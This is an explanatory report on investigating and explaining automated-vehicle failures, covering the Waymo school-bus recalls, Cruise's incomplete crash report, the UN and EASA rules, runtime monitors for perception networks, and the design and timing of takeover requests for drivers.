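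To explain a failure, engineers need the sensor data, the exact software version and a record of what the software detected, predicted and planned. If the model does not learn while in service, they can run the recorded inputs through the same network again, then vary them to learn under what other conditions the failure occurs.

A car's cameras and other sensors can produce more data than it is practical to keep, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance which events are worth saving in detail. A car that saved detailed data only after a collision or hard braking would keep very little about a failure that involved neither, such as driving past a stopped bus.

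### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October its engineers analysed a rise in similar events and traced them to the August release.

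NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In a letter that December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency told Waymo that it wanted to identify "the scope of the issue" and any similar incidents. The white paper had said investigators would need similar information.

In the recall report it filed on 10 December, Waymo described a conflict between two behaviours. Its cars are supposed to wait for a school bus, but they also have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school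 bus or another priority vehicle. Getting out of the way then took precedence over waiting, and the car drove past the bus.

This explanation identifies the release, the older feature and how they interacted, none of which an investigator could have worked out from a school bus's camera footage. But Waymo didn't explain in the report why the new predictions were wrong.

Waymo's fix made that gap less important. The software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. If this works, the car will wait even if the prediction is wrong, whatever the reason. Engineers who can't fully determine the scope of a fault can sometimes make it harmless by restricting what the system may do with a wrong result. This restriction, though, depends on the software recognising that the signals are on.

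The recall covered all 3,067 vehicles capable of driverless operation that had run a software release issued on or after 20 August but before the release of 5 November 2025. Waymo could be this precise because it owns all the cars and knows which software each one has. But the scope of the failure, in the white paper's sense, is the set of situations in which it occurs, not a list of vehicles. Waymo described those situations as encounters in which the software had determined that the car might be in the way, a condition that nobody watching from the street could recognise.

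NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a later recall of Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 systems, with software going back to March 2022. This fault had apparently been in the cars for about four years, while the school-bus fault had arrived with a single release.

Waymo installed the school-bus fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported no collisions and 12 related citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one every four days. If that rate had continued, the chance of 13 days without a citation would have been less than 5%, ignoring weekends and holidays. Counting citations could therefore show within weeks whether this fix was working, although counting can't rule out a one-in-a-billion failure.

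The update did not work completely. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

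Waymo's explanation of the autumn incidents, even if correct, does not appear to cover an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote employee a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence looks different from the one in Waymo's recall report, since the car was apparently waiting for an answer about the signals rather than making way for the bus.

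In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and determine what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said every affected car had the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The fix may well have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and incidents after the fix could accumulate for much longer. Waymo also says that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, but citations count only the violations that somebody notices and pursues. Even if the rate fell, the original explanation and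 fix did not account for every way a Waymo car could pass a stopped bus.

When problems arose around construction zones in 2026, Waymo restricted driving on freeways until it could identify and address the root causes (NHTSA, 2026). It began updating the cars on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. Narrowing the operational design domain is a sensible response when nobody can explain a failure yet, because it removes the situations where the failure is most likely to recur. But a company can lift the restriction too early. On 30 November, Rivers reported recalls of the whole fleet after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An investigation of scope should establish whether the closed-lane incidents share a cause with the earlier ones.

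### Cruise's incomplete account

Waymo's case also shows how much outsiders depend on the company for an explanation. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete account of a far more serious incident.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a reasonable minimal risk manoeuvre, but here it caused further injury.

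Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian after initially stopping. Without that detail, the crash looked like another driver's fault, and no other Cruise car seemed to need attention. But the dragging meant that other Cruise cars could make the same mistake after a collision. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to correct how they respond after a crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A regulator that relies on a company's explanation therefore needs access to the underlying recordings, or at least a credible penalty for omissions.

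### What the UN rules require

The UN rules on automated driving systems, approved in June 2026, turn much of this into duties for manufacturers, but they are not yet in force as an international regulation. United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object by the end of January 2027. The United States does not belong to that agreement, but it took part in the parallel global technical regulation, which countries have to incorporate into their own laws.

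The rules set a general standard instead of specifying the technology. According to AUTOCRYPT, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs reported that a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The manufacturer's safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* also lists audits of the manufacturer's safety management system and a requirement to show that its simulations and road tests are credible. Credibility matters because no company can drive three billion hours before approval, so each will have to rely partly on simulation. Even a billion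 simulated hours may be weak evidence of safety if the simulation misrepresents how buses or pedestrians behave.

Connected Automated Driving's summary contains no separate requirement to explain the neural network. A manufacturer could include such an explanation in its safety case, or rely on tests and technical safeguards. This flexibility is reasonable while methods for explaining networks remain unreliable, but it relies heavily on the authority's ability to challenge the manufacturer's argument.

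Once the cars are in service, manufacturers must monitor them and report "critical and significant occurrences." The draft also required manufacturers to investigate these occurrences, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under such a system, an authority should not have to learn of a pattern from the news. But if a car drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, whether the manufacturer must report it promptly depends on how the rules define an occurrence.

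According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments in October 2026 that would give the classes of occurrence more objective, measurable criteria. The Commission also wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would matter most in the first hours after a serious crash, when the manufacturer must decide whether to keep thousands of identical cars on the road before anyone knows the scope of the failure.

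## How does a system know when to hand over, and can it say why?

The driver of a car that can hand over control may be looking at a phone, so the car needs some way to detect when its own software has become unreliable.

In 2021 Delseny and colleagues wrote that systems of this kind did not yet use machine learning. Designers could therefore plan explanations in advance, using a model of the situations the system might meet. If a conventional program hands over because the car is leaving the mapped motorway, the programmer who wrote that rule can also write the message explaining the handover.

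The remark is out of date, at least for perception. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes deep neural networks as the basis of the best current methods for detecting objects, including in autonomous driving. Other parts of a handover system, such as the rule that sends the request, can still be conventional. But when a network interprets the road, the car may have to hand over because the network can't reliably interpret a particular image, and nobody could have prepared a message for that.

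### From camera image to takeover request

Engineers try to catch such cases with a runtime monitor, which works alongside the network while the car is driving. The network looks for vehicles, people and lane lines in each camera picture. The monitor examines the picture, the network's internal numbers or its output, and computes a score that should rise as the network becomes less reliable. The car drives on unless the score exceeds a threshold that engineers set in advance, in which case it sends a takeover request or enters a safe mode, for example by slowing down or starting a minimal risk manoeuvre.

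The right choice among these responses depends on how much time is left, so engineers have to test how the system responds to a problem as well as whether it detects one. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle that should switch to a simpler, predictable fallback when its monitors find a problem. The initial evaluation showed that the monitors could detect problems, but it did not test the switch to the fallback.

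### Three triggers

A car built for European roads might misread a traffic sign for several reasons, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. If the sign is Chinese, the car is outside its operational design domain. If the sign is European but very rare, the training data may have contained too few examples. Even if the data contained enough examples, the network may have failed to learn the sign because of how engineers set up the training.

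The car can detect that it is in the wrong country by comparing its satellite position with a map. Many other limits of the design domain, such as speed and time of day, are also measurable. Engineers can check a rule that triggers a handover at such a limit like any other conventional software, and the rule is also the reason for the handover.

A rare road sign can appear in the right country and in perfect weather, so rules about location and weather would not catch it. The monitor has to learn what the training data looked like and flag inputs that differ, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. A road sign the network failed to learn may still look ordinary, in which case the monitor has to check the network's behaviour for evidence that it is uncertain or wrong.

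### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A common measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance. The software first reduces a picture to a list of numbers, z, called features. From the training pictures, engineers calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The distance is

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

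With only one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also takes account of unusual combinations.

Suppose the features are the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. On a sunny day both might be 2 above average, which gives a distance of about 2.1. If the sky is 2 above average but the road is 2 below, the distance is about 8.9. Neither brightness is extreme by itself, but a very bright sky rarely goes with such a dark road.

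If the features follow a normal distribution, about 1% of ordinary pictures will have a distance above 3.03. With a threshold of 3.03, the sunny picture would pass and the strange one would trigger an alert. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses the same distance to decide when to switch controllers for a particle beam.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that the method assumes the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud, and real data may not. According to *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the method also often misses unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. For example, an electric scooter might pass as a bicycle even if it moves quite differently.

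### Measuring how unsure the model is

One way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks, an ensemble, for the same task and see how much they disagree. If M networks give the predictions y₁ to y_M, with an average of ȳ, their disagreement is the variance

u = (1/M) × [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_M − ȳ)²]

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to the car ahead as 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 metres. The variance is 0.4, so the estimates typically differ from the average by about 0.6 metres. In fog, the same networks might give 25, 30, 40, 50 and 55 metres. The average is still 40, but the estimates now typically differ from it by about 11 metres, which is a good reason not to rely on the average.

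Networks tend to agree on scenes similar to many in their training data, but they can also agree on a wrong answer if they all learned from the same incomplete data. In the simulated driving tests of *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), disagreement about the car's planned path rose before one collision, but the method failed to predict some other dangerous situations. Disagreement also doesn't show whether the networks had too few similar training examples or the scene is inherently unpredictable, such as when a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb.

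Conformal prediction instead adds a safety margin to a single network's output. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that draws a box around the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Engineers set aside n labelled pictures and measure how far each side of the predicted box falls short of the real runway. If they accept a risk α that the box misses part of the runway, they can allot a quarter of that risk to each side. They then sort each side's errors from smallest to largest and move that side outward by the error whose position in the list is (n + 1)(1 − α/4), rounded up.

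With 999 pictures and an accepted risk of 10%, that is the 975th smallest error. If that error is six pixels on the left, they move the left side of every new box outwards by six pixels. With all four sides moved this way, the box will contain the whole runway at least 90% of the time, provided the network has found it at all.

This guarantee holds only on average over many pictures, and only if new pictures come from the same conditions as the ones set aside. It may fail in fog if the pictures set aside all showed clear weather, so the system still needs a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. A fixed six-pixel margin is also the same for easy and difficult pictures, so the system can't use it to decide when to hand over.

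### What monitors catch in tests

Dario and colleagues tested a chain of three monitors on a runway detector. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal landing. Another flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the image is). The third compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.

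| Monitor | Rejected, and the detector was wrong (% of all pictures) | Rejected, but the detector was right (% of all pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Unusual picture | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Network's internal features | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected nearly a third of all pictures unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system. The figures slightly understate the position monitor's performance, though, because an aircraft outside its landing limits is outside the design domain even if the detector finds the runway.

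The researchers also added artificial damage to the pictures. With even the mildest random noise, the monitor for unusual pictures caught every error, but only because it rejected practically every picture, including the 68% that the detector still handled correctly. With the heaviest noise, the monitor of internal features caught less than 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, which the noise also disrupts. They recommend checking both the picture before the network processes it and the network's behaviour afterwards.

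Unfamiliarity can also be a poor guide to failure in driving. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by more than two metres on average, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. They measured how often a monitor gave a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Unfamiliarity scores achieved 0.50 to 0.53, where guessing would achieve 0.50. A monitor trained on examples of failure achieved 0.90 using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path.

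But most of that success came from predicting disagreement with the human driver, which isn't always dangerous. When Advani and colleagues asked a similar monitor to predict whether the planned path would come within a metre of another road user, it scored only 0.70. They also used recorded drives, so the network's plans never affected what happened next. Unfamiliarity did better, at up to 0.73, for a different network that maps lanes. An unfamiliar scene is sometimes a difficult one, but engineers have to check whether this holds for each task.

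### Why most alerts can be false

Even a much better monitor could produce mostly false alerts, because situations beyond the system's limits should be rare. Suppose that one minute in 10,000 is truly beyond them. The monitor catches 95% of such minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 10,000 minutes, we would expect 0.95 real alerts and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

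0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9%

A driver who used the system for an hour a day would get a false alert about every 100 minutes of use and a real one about twice a year. Even if the system caught every dangerous minute, still only 1% of its alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 ordinary minutes to about one in 10,500.

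The time unit matters too, because a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the pictures from a camera taking 30 a second raises 18 false flags a minute. Designers can reduce this by averaging the score over several pictures, as Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, but this also delays real alerts.

After dozens of false alerts, a driver will reasonably expect the next one to be false. They may finish reading a message or look for the problem before taking the wheel, even though the manufacturer's safety case assumes a prompt response. If the car reacts automatically, a false alert could make it brake hard on a clear road. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) warns that such reactions create new risks as well as eroding trust. Giving a clear reason for an alert might help the driver check it faster, but it can't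 make the monitor more accurate.

Measurable limits are less prone to this problem. If a system hands over because the car has left the motorway, the driver can see that the alert was correct.

### From a score to a reason

A Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 shows that an input is very unusual but not why. Hodge and colleagues list several possible causes of unusual inputs, including blurred camera images, a vibrating sensor mounting and more fog than the designers expected. The right response may depend on the cause. The driver could switch the system back on once the fog clears, but not if the camera is broken.

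The score can mislead a driver about which part of the car is faulty. Mao and colleagues tested a small physical car with problems that included darkness, blur, biased steering and delayed processing. The steering fault raised the image score because it pushed the car off its usual path, and the camera soon recorded the track from unfamiliar positions. This helps detection, but a driver who learns only that the camera view is unfamiliar might suspect the camera instead of the steering.

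Mao and colleagues also computed a separate Mahalanobis distance from the steering commands and the software's predictions of what would happen next. This distance barely improved the car's estimates of its own safety, but it gave a more direct sign of a control fault. Several scores with different inputs can therefore narrow down the cause of a problem in cases where one overall score can't.

A system can also recognise failures that have happened before. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) sorts a robot's inspection runs into successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases, and classifies about 91% correctly with its best-balanced settings. Engineers can write explanations for known failures in advance, but they can't do this for unfamiliar cases.

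*Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) proposes generating the explanation from predicted failures. The car would simulate many possible futures, score each by how well it turns out, and group futures with similar scores. It would treat any group that is both likely and bad as a probable failure, then look for the shortest combination of prepared descriptions that fits the group.

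Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated futures end in a crash, and a truck is merging from the right in all 200. The software could combine "truck", "merging" and "right" into a warning. But if "truck" is not among its prepared descriptions, the warning will be vaguer or wrong. Grouping futures by value could also mix different dangers, since hitting a truck and hitting a barrier may be equally bad. Tabrez and colleagues planned two simulator studies of the idea but reported no results, so the paper doesn't show that such labels help drivers.

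Yang and Wang write safety rules first, so nobody has to interpret a score. One of their rules requires the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with more than 80% confidence in at least 90% of video frames. When the network breaks the rule, the alert identifies the rule, the size of the violation and the signals involved. This accurately explains why the monitor raised the alert, but not why the network's confidence fell.

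### When no request comes

In a silent failure, the network is confidently wrong and nothing warns the rest of the system. Yang and Wang tested their rule-based monitor on such failures in a driving simulator. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed silently 31 times and the monitor caught 29. In one caught failure, low sun blinded the camera and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected the failure because the pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

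In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that forbids the label "statue" when the object is actually a pedestrian. This rule can be applied in a simulator, where the true label of every object is available, but a car on the road has no such labels. It would need independent evidence, perhaps from another sensor or a different network, as in *Connected Dependability Cage*, where one monitor checks for disagreement between different perception models.

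The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scenario, so the test is too small to rule out the frequent false alarms described above.

A system can also check its output against known facts about the world. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates the corners of a runway and estimates its own uncertainty. Because such a network can report low uncertainty even when it is wrong about an unfamiliar image, the software calculates the aircraft's position from the predicted corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position. If the two sets of corners don't match well enough, it rejects the prediction. Satellite navigation receivers use the same method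 to find faulty signals. The check should catch a misplaced corner, but it could miss the error if the network mistakes a parallel runway of the same shape for the right one.

If every check misses the problem, the driver has to notice it unaided. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews experiments on these silent failures. In one, drivers who were busy with other tasks reacted more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often after lane keeping failed. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they had been driving manually.

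Silent failures are especially serious in autonomy with handover because the system allows the driver to be busy with something else. A better explanation in the takeover request can't help if the car never sends the request. The manufacturer has to either make silent failures rare enough by technical means or require the driver to watch the road, which turns the system into supervised autonomy.

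### What EASA expects of monitors

EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers most of the steps from input to alert. Under objective EXP-04, a company should design the system to report a confidence level for its output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. EXP-05 calls for a monitor that checks whether inputs stay within the design domain in both range and distribution, so it covers unfamiliar inputs as well as those outside measurable limits. EXP-06 and EXP-07 call for similar checks on the system's outputs and confidence levels.

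Two further objectives concern the person who receives the alert. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the monitors' results. Under EXP-19, users should get information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action.

None of these objectives sets a maximum rate of false alarms or requires an alert to identify its cause. Training can make up for some of the missing explanation. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system beforehand and later use to interpret its behaviour. A pilot who knows that the runway detector often makes errors in low sun can guess the reason for an alert at sunset, even if the monitor provides only a score.

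## What should a takeover request tell the operator?

A driver who receives a takeover request may have spent the last half hour answering email. Delseny and colleagues write that, within a very short time, this driver needs to be aware of the situation, understand the reason for taking over, and know what problem the system couldn't solve and which actions are possible.

In the earlier example of a motorway crash, a police officer is waving traffic towards the exit. To be aware of the situation, the operator needs to know that the cars ahead have stopped and that a lorry is close on the right. The reason for the request is that the software can't drive past this point. The problem it couldn't solve is interpreting the officer's hand signals. The possible actions are to brake and follow the officer's directions.

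The reason to take the wheel and the problem ahead overlap, but a driver can know one without the other. A message that automated driving is about to end gives the driver a good reason to take over, but a driver who hears only that may watch the queue of cars and overlook the police officer.

Delseny and colleagues think it is more useful for the driver to understand the fail-safe strategy, meaning what the system does when it can't continue and why, than the model's internal logic. A driver who knows that the car will otherwise stop in its lane can judge how urgent the request is and what will happen if they hesitate. Delseny and colleagues argue that the driver doesn't need to understand the internal logic, because the network's calculations no longer determine where the car goes once the driver has control. Details about those calculations may even be harmful, because the driver may have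 to react quickly.

This argument is convincing for the first few seconds, when the driver needs to understand the situation and the possible actions before turning the wheel. The driver needs to know the cause later, when deciding whether to switch the system back on, so that part of the explanation can often wait until the car is safely past the hazard.

The list leaves out whether the transfer is complete. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa et al., 2025) describes a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant. The operators did not properly complete a switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. A driver could make a similar mistake by touching the wheel and assuming that this also gives them control of the brakes. The display therefore has to show who is driving throughout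 the transfer.

### How many words fit into seven seconds?

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the system can't continue, such as an obstacle in the lane. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds. At a constant 100 km/h, a car covers about 194 metres in that time.

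The car covers part of this distance before the driver does anything. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The review cites a 2019 analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, in which the mean takeover times from the studies averaged 2.72 seconds. The car travels about 76 metres in that time, which leaves 4.28 seconds and 119 metres.

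To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car must slow down at v²/(2d). From 100 km/h, stopping within 119 metres takes about 3.2 m/s², which is firm braking but well within a car's ability. A driver who waits longer has to brake harder. If the car can manage 8 m/s² on a dry road, it needs 48 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within about 5.3 seconds of the request. After that, the driver can avoid the obstacle only by steering around it.

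People often speak at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. A message meant to influence the driver's first action has to end within the first 2.72 seconds, which allows about seven words. About 11 more words would fit into the remaining 4.28 seconds, but the driver would be steering or braking while listening.

The table applies the same speaking rate to messages that researchers have played to people in driving simulators. The two shortest come from *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). The 15-word request comes from *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, an experiment in which some drivers were allowed to sleep. The longest comes from *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021). Participants heard it in German, so the table uses the length of the researchers' English version.

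| Message | Words | Speaking time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 2 | 0.8 s | 22 m |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 7 | 2.8 s | 78 m |
| A request to take over promptly, with a 30-second deadline | 15 | 6 s | 167 m |
| A warning about an erratic driver near a construction zone, with a possible cause and an instruction | 35 | 14 s | 389 m |

The 35-word message covers most of the four needs. It describes the other car's behaviour, suggests that its driver may be ill or drunk, and gives the point by which the listener must take over. But it lasts twice as long as the usual time budget, so with a seven-second warning, the car would reach the construction zone before the listener heard the instruction.

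Designers can convey a takeover request faster by using more than one sense. An icon can show the required action while a voice gives the reason, and a vibrating seat can get the attention of a driver who is looking at a phone. But the driver still has to interpret all of these signals.

### Why the average driver is a poor guide

In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 19 metres in the shorter time and 550 metres in the longer one. These are group averages, so some drivers must have been slower still. In their review, Liang and colleagues also report a long tail of slow drivers, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for many people.

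Part of the variation in takeover time comes from the situation. The review cites a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Drivers in heavy traffic have more to look at before they can safely move, and a takeover request can't remove all that work.

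The type of hazard matters too. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator take over because of either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. The manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian. Whether drivers were also talking or doing a memory task made less difference. Unlike a crashed car, a pedestrian may have moved by the time the driver has heard where they are, so for a moving hazard, a message that gets the driver to look in the right direction is probably more useful than a detailed description.

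Takeover times from real cars can also be much shorter than those from simulators. The review's average for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers was 1.14 seconds. One likely reason is that test drivers are usually already watching the road, unlike someone watching a film.

### Regaining control before regaining awareness

A driver with a short takeover time starts steering or braking quickly, but may not yet understand what is happening. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver may see brake lights and slow down without knowing that a motorcycle is close behind.

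According to the review, the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready doesn't change much between situations, probably because it is largely a reflex. Understanding the situation takes longer. The review cites an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers who had seven seconds to take over still had low situation awareness.

Wiehr and colleagues cite a rough sequence from earlier research. Drivers look at the road after three to four seconds. By seven or eight seconds they have put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals and pressed a button to confirm the takeover. They first glance at the mirror and instruments after 12 to 15 seconds. On this timetable, a driver with a seven-second warning could easily change lanes without checking the mirror. Another experiment they cite found that drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control.

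A car can't easily tell whether the driver is ready to take over. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, point out that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weak signs of a safe takeover. Their model of the driver includes errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to approaching objects and a delay before acting, and it adjusts its estimates of these limits from the driver's first steering and pedal movements. In tests with 41 people, it predicted more of the dangerous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that didn't adjust. A car could use such a prediction to correct a bad manoeuvre, which may help more than another message at that moment.

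Drivers also need spare capacity, which is the difference between what they feel able to handle and what the situation demands. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 of the 513 simulated takeovers completed by 57 drivers. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity. A long explanation could therefore improve a driver's awareness while leaving less capacity for driving.

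### Do explained requests improve driving?

Recent experiments suggest that extra information slightly delays a driver's first reaction but can make the manoeuvre smoother. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, tested 40 people in a driving simulator. Each took over 18 times when a construction zone blocked the middle lane of a motorway, and had to choose a lane without hitting cars approaching from behind.

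The plain request was a red circle, a vibration in the seat, or both. An instructional request directed the driver to the safer lane with an arrow or a moving vibration. An informative request showed which side a car was approaching on. Drivers first reacted 1.45 seconds after the plain request, 1.61 seconds after the instructional one and 1.58 seconds after the informative one. At the 60 mph used in the experiment, a car travels about four metres in the extra time. The type of information made no reliable overall difference to when drivers began to steer around the obstacle.

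When the request combined an icon with vibration, the strongest acceleration during the manoeuvre averaged 9.1 m/s² after the plain alert, 8.1 after the instruction and 7.6 after the information. Drivers who knew the other car's position apparently planned a gentler manoeuvre. That benefit outweighs the four metres if the driver has several seconds left, but the distance could matter if the warning comes very late.

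The way the car presents the information also matters. Drivers who received instructions only through vibration took 2.94 seconds to begin steering, the slowest result in the experiment, probably because they had to work out what the pattern meant. The icon and vibration together averaged 2.13 seconds across the different messages, compared with about 2.5 seconds for either alone. Half of the participants wore earplugs and headphones to simulate hearing loss. Chu and colleagues found that this had no significant effect, although with 20 people in each group they could have missed a small one.

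None of these requests explained why the car was handing over control. The reason was always a construction zone, and participants had practised with one beforehand. The experiment therefore tested two of the white paper's four needs, awareness of the situation and the possible actions. All the requests were valid, so the experiment doesn't show how drivers would respond after dozens of false alerts.

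An informative cue can also speed up a response if it gives people time to prepare. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026), 45 people watched videos of a moving car and pressed buttons to change its lane or speed. Some cues showed which task was coming, and others showed only that there would be one. People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after an informative cue and 628 after an uninformative one.

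In about half of the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, a task that stood in for a distraction such as a ringing phone. In those trials, the advantage of the informative cue fell from 50 to 37 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels less than 40 centimetres in the 13 milliseconds lost. The advantage was greatest at the start of the experiment and shrank with practice, so informative requests may help inexperienced drivers most.

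The results of the two experiments may seem to conflict because they measured different things. Berger and colleagues measured the response to a task that appeared after the cue, so participants had already had time to understand the cue. Chu and colleagues measured response time from the moment the request appeared, so it included the time drivers spent interpreting the request. Together, the results suggest that information works best when it arrives before the driver has to act.

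Koo and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this subject, though it didn't involve takeover requests. They tested 64 students in a simulator whose car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a pedestrian. About a second before the car braked, 16 students heard how it was acting ("Car is braking"), 16 heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), 16 heard both and 16 heard nothing.

The researchers recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, and found a significant difference in only one, how often the car went over the edge of the road. This happened 2.81 times on average for students who heard only how the car was acting, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that the "how" message alone made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering.

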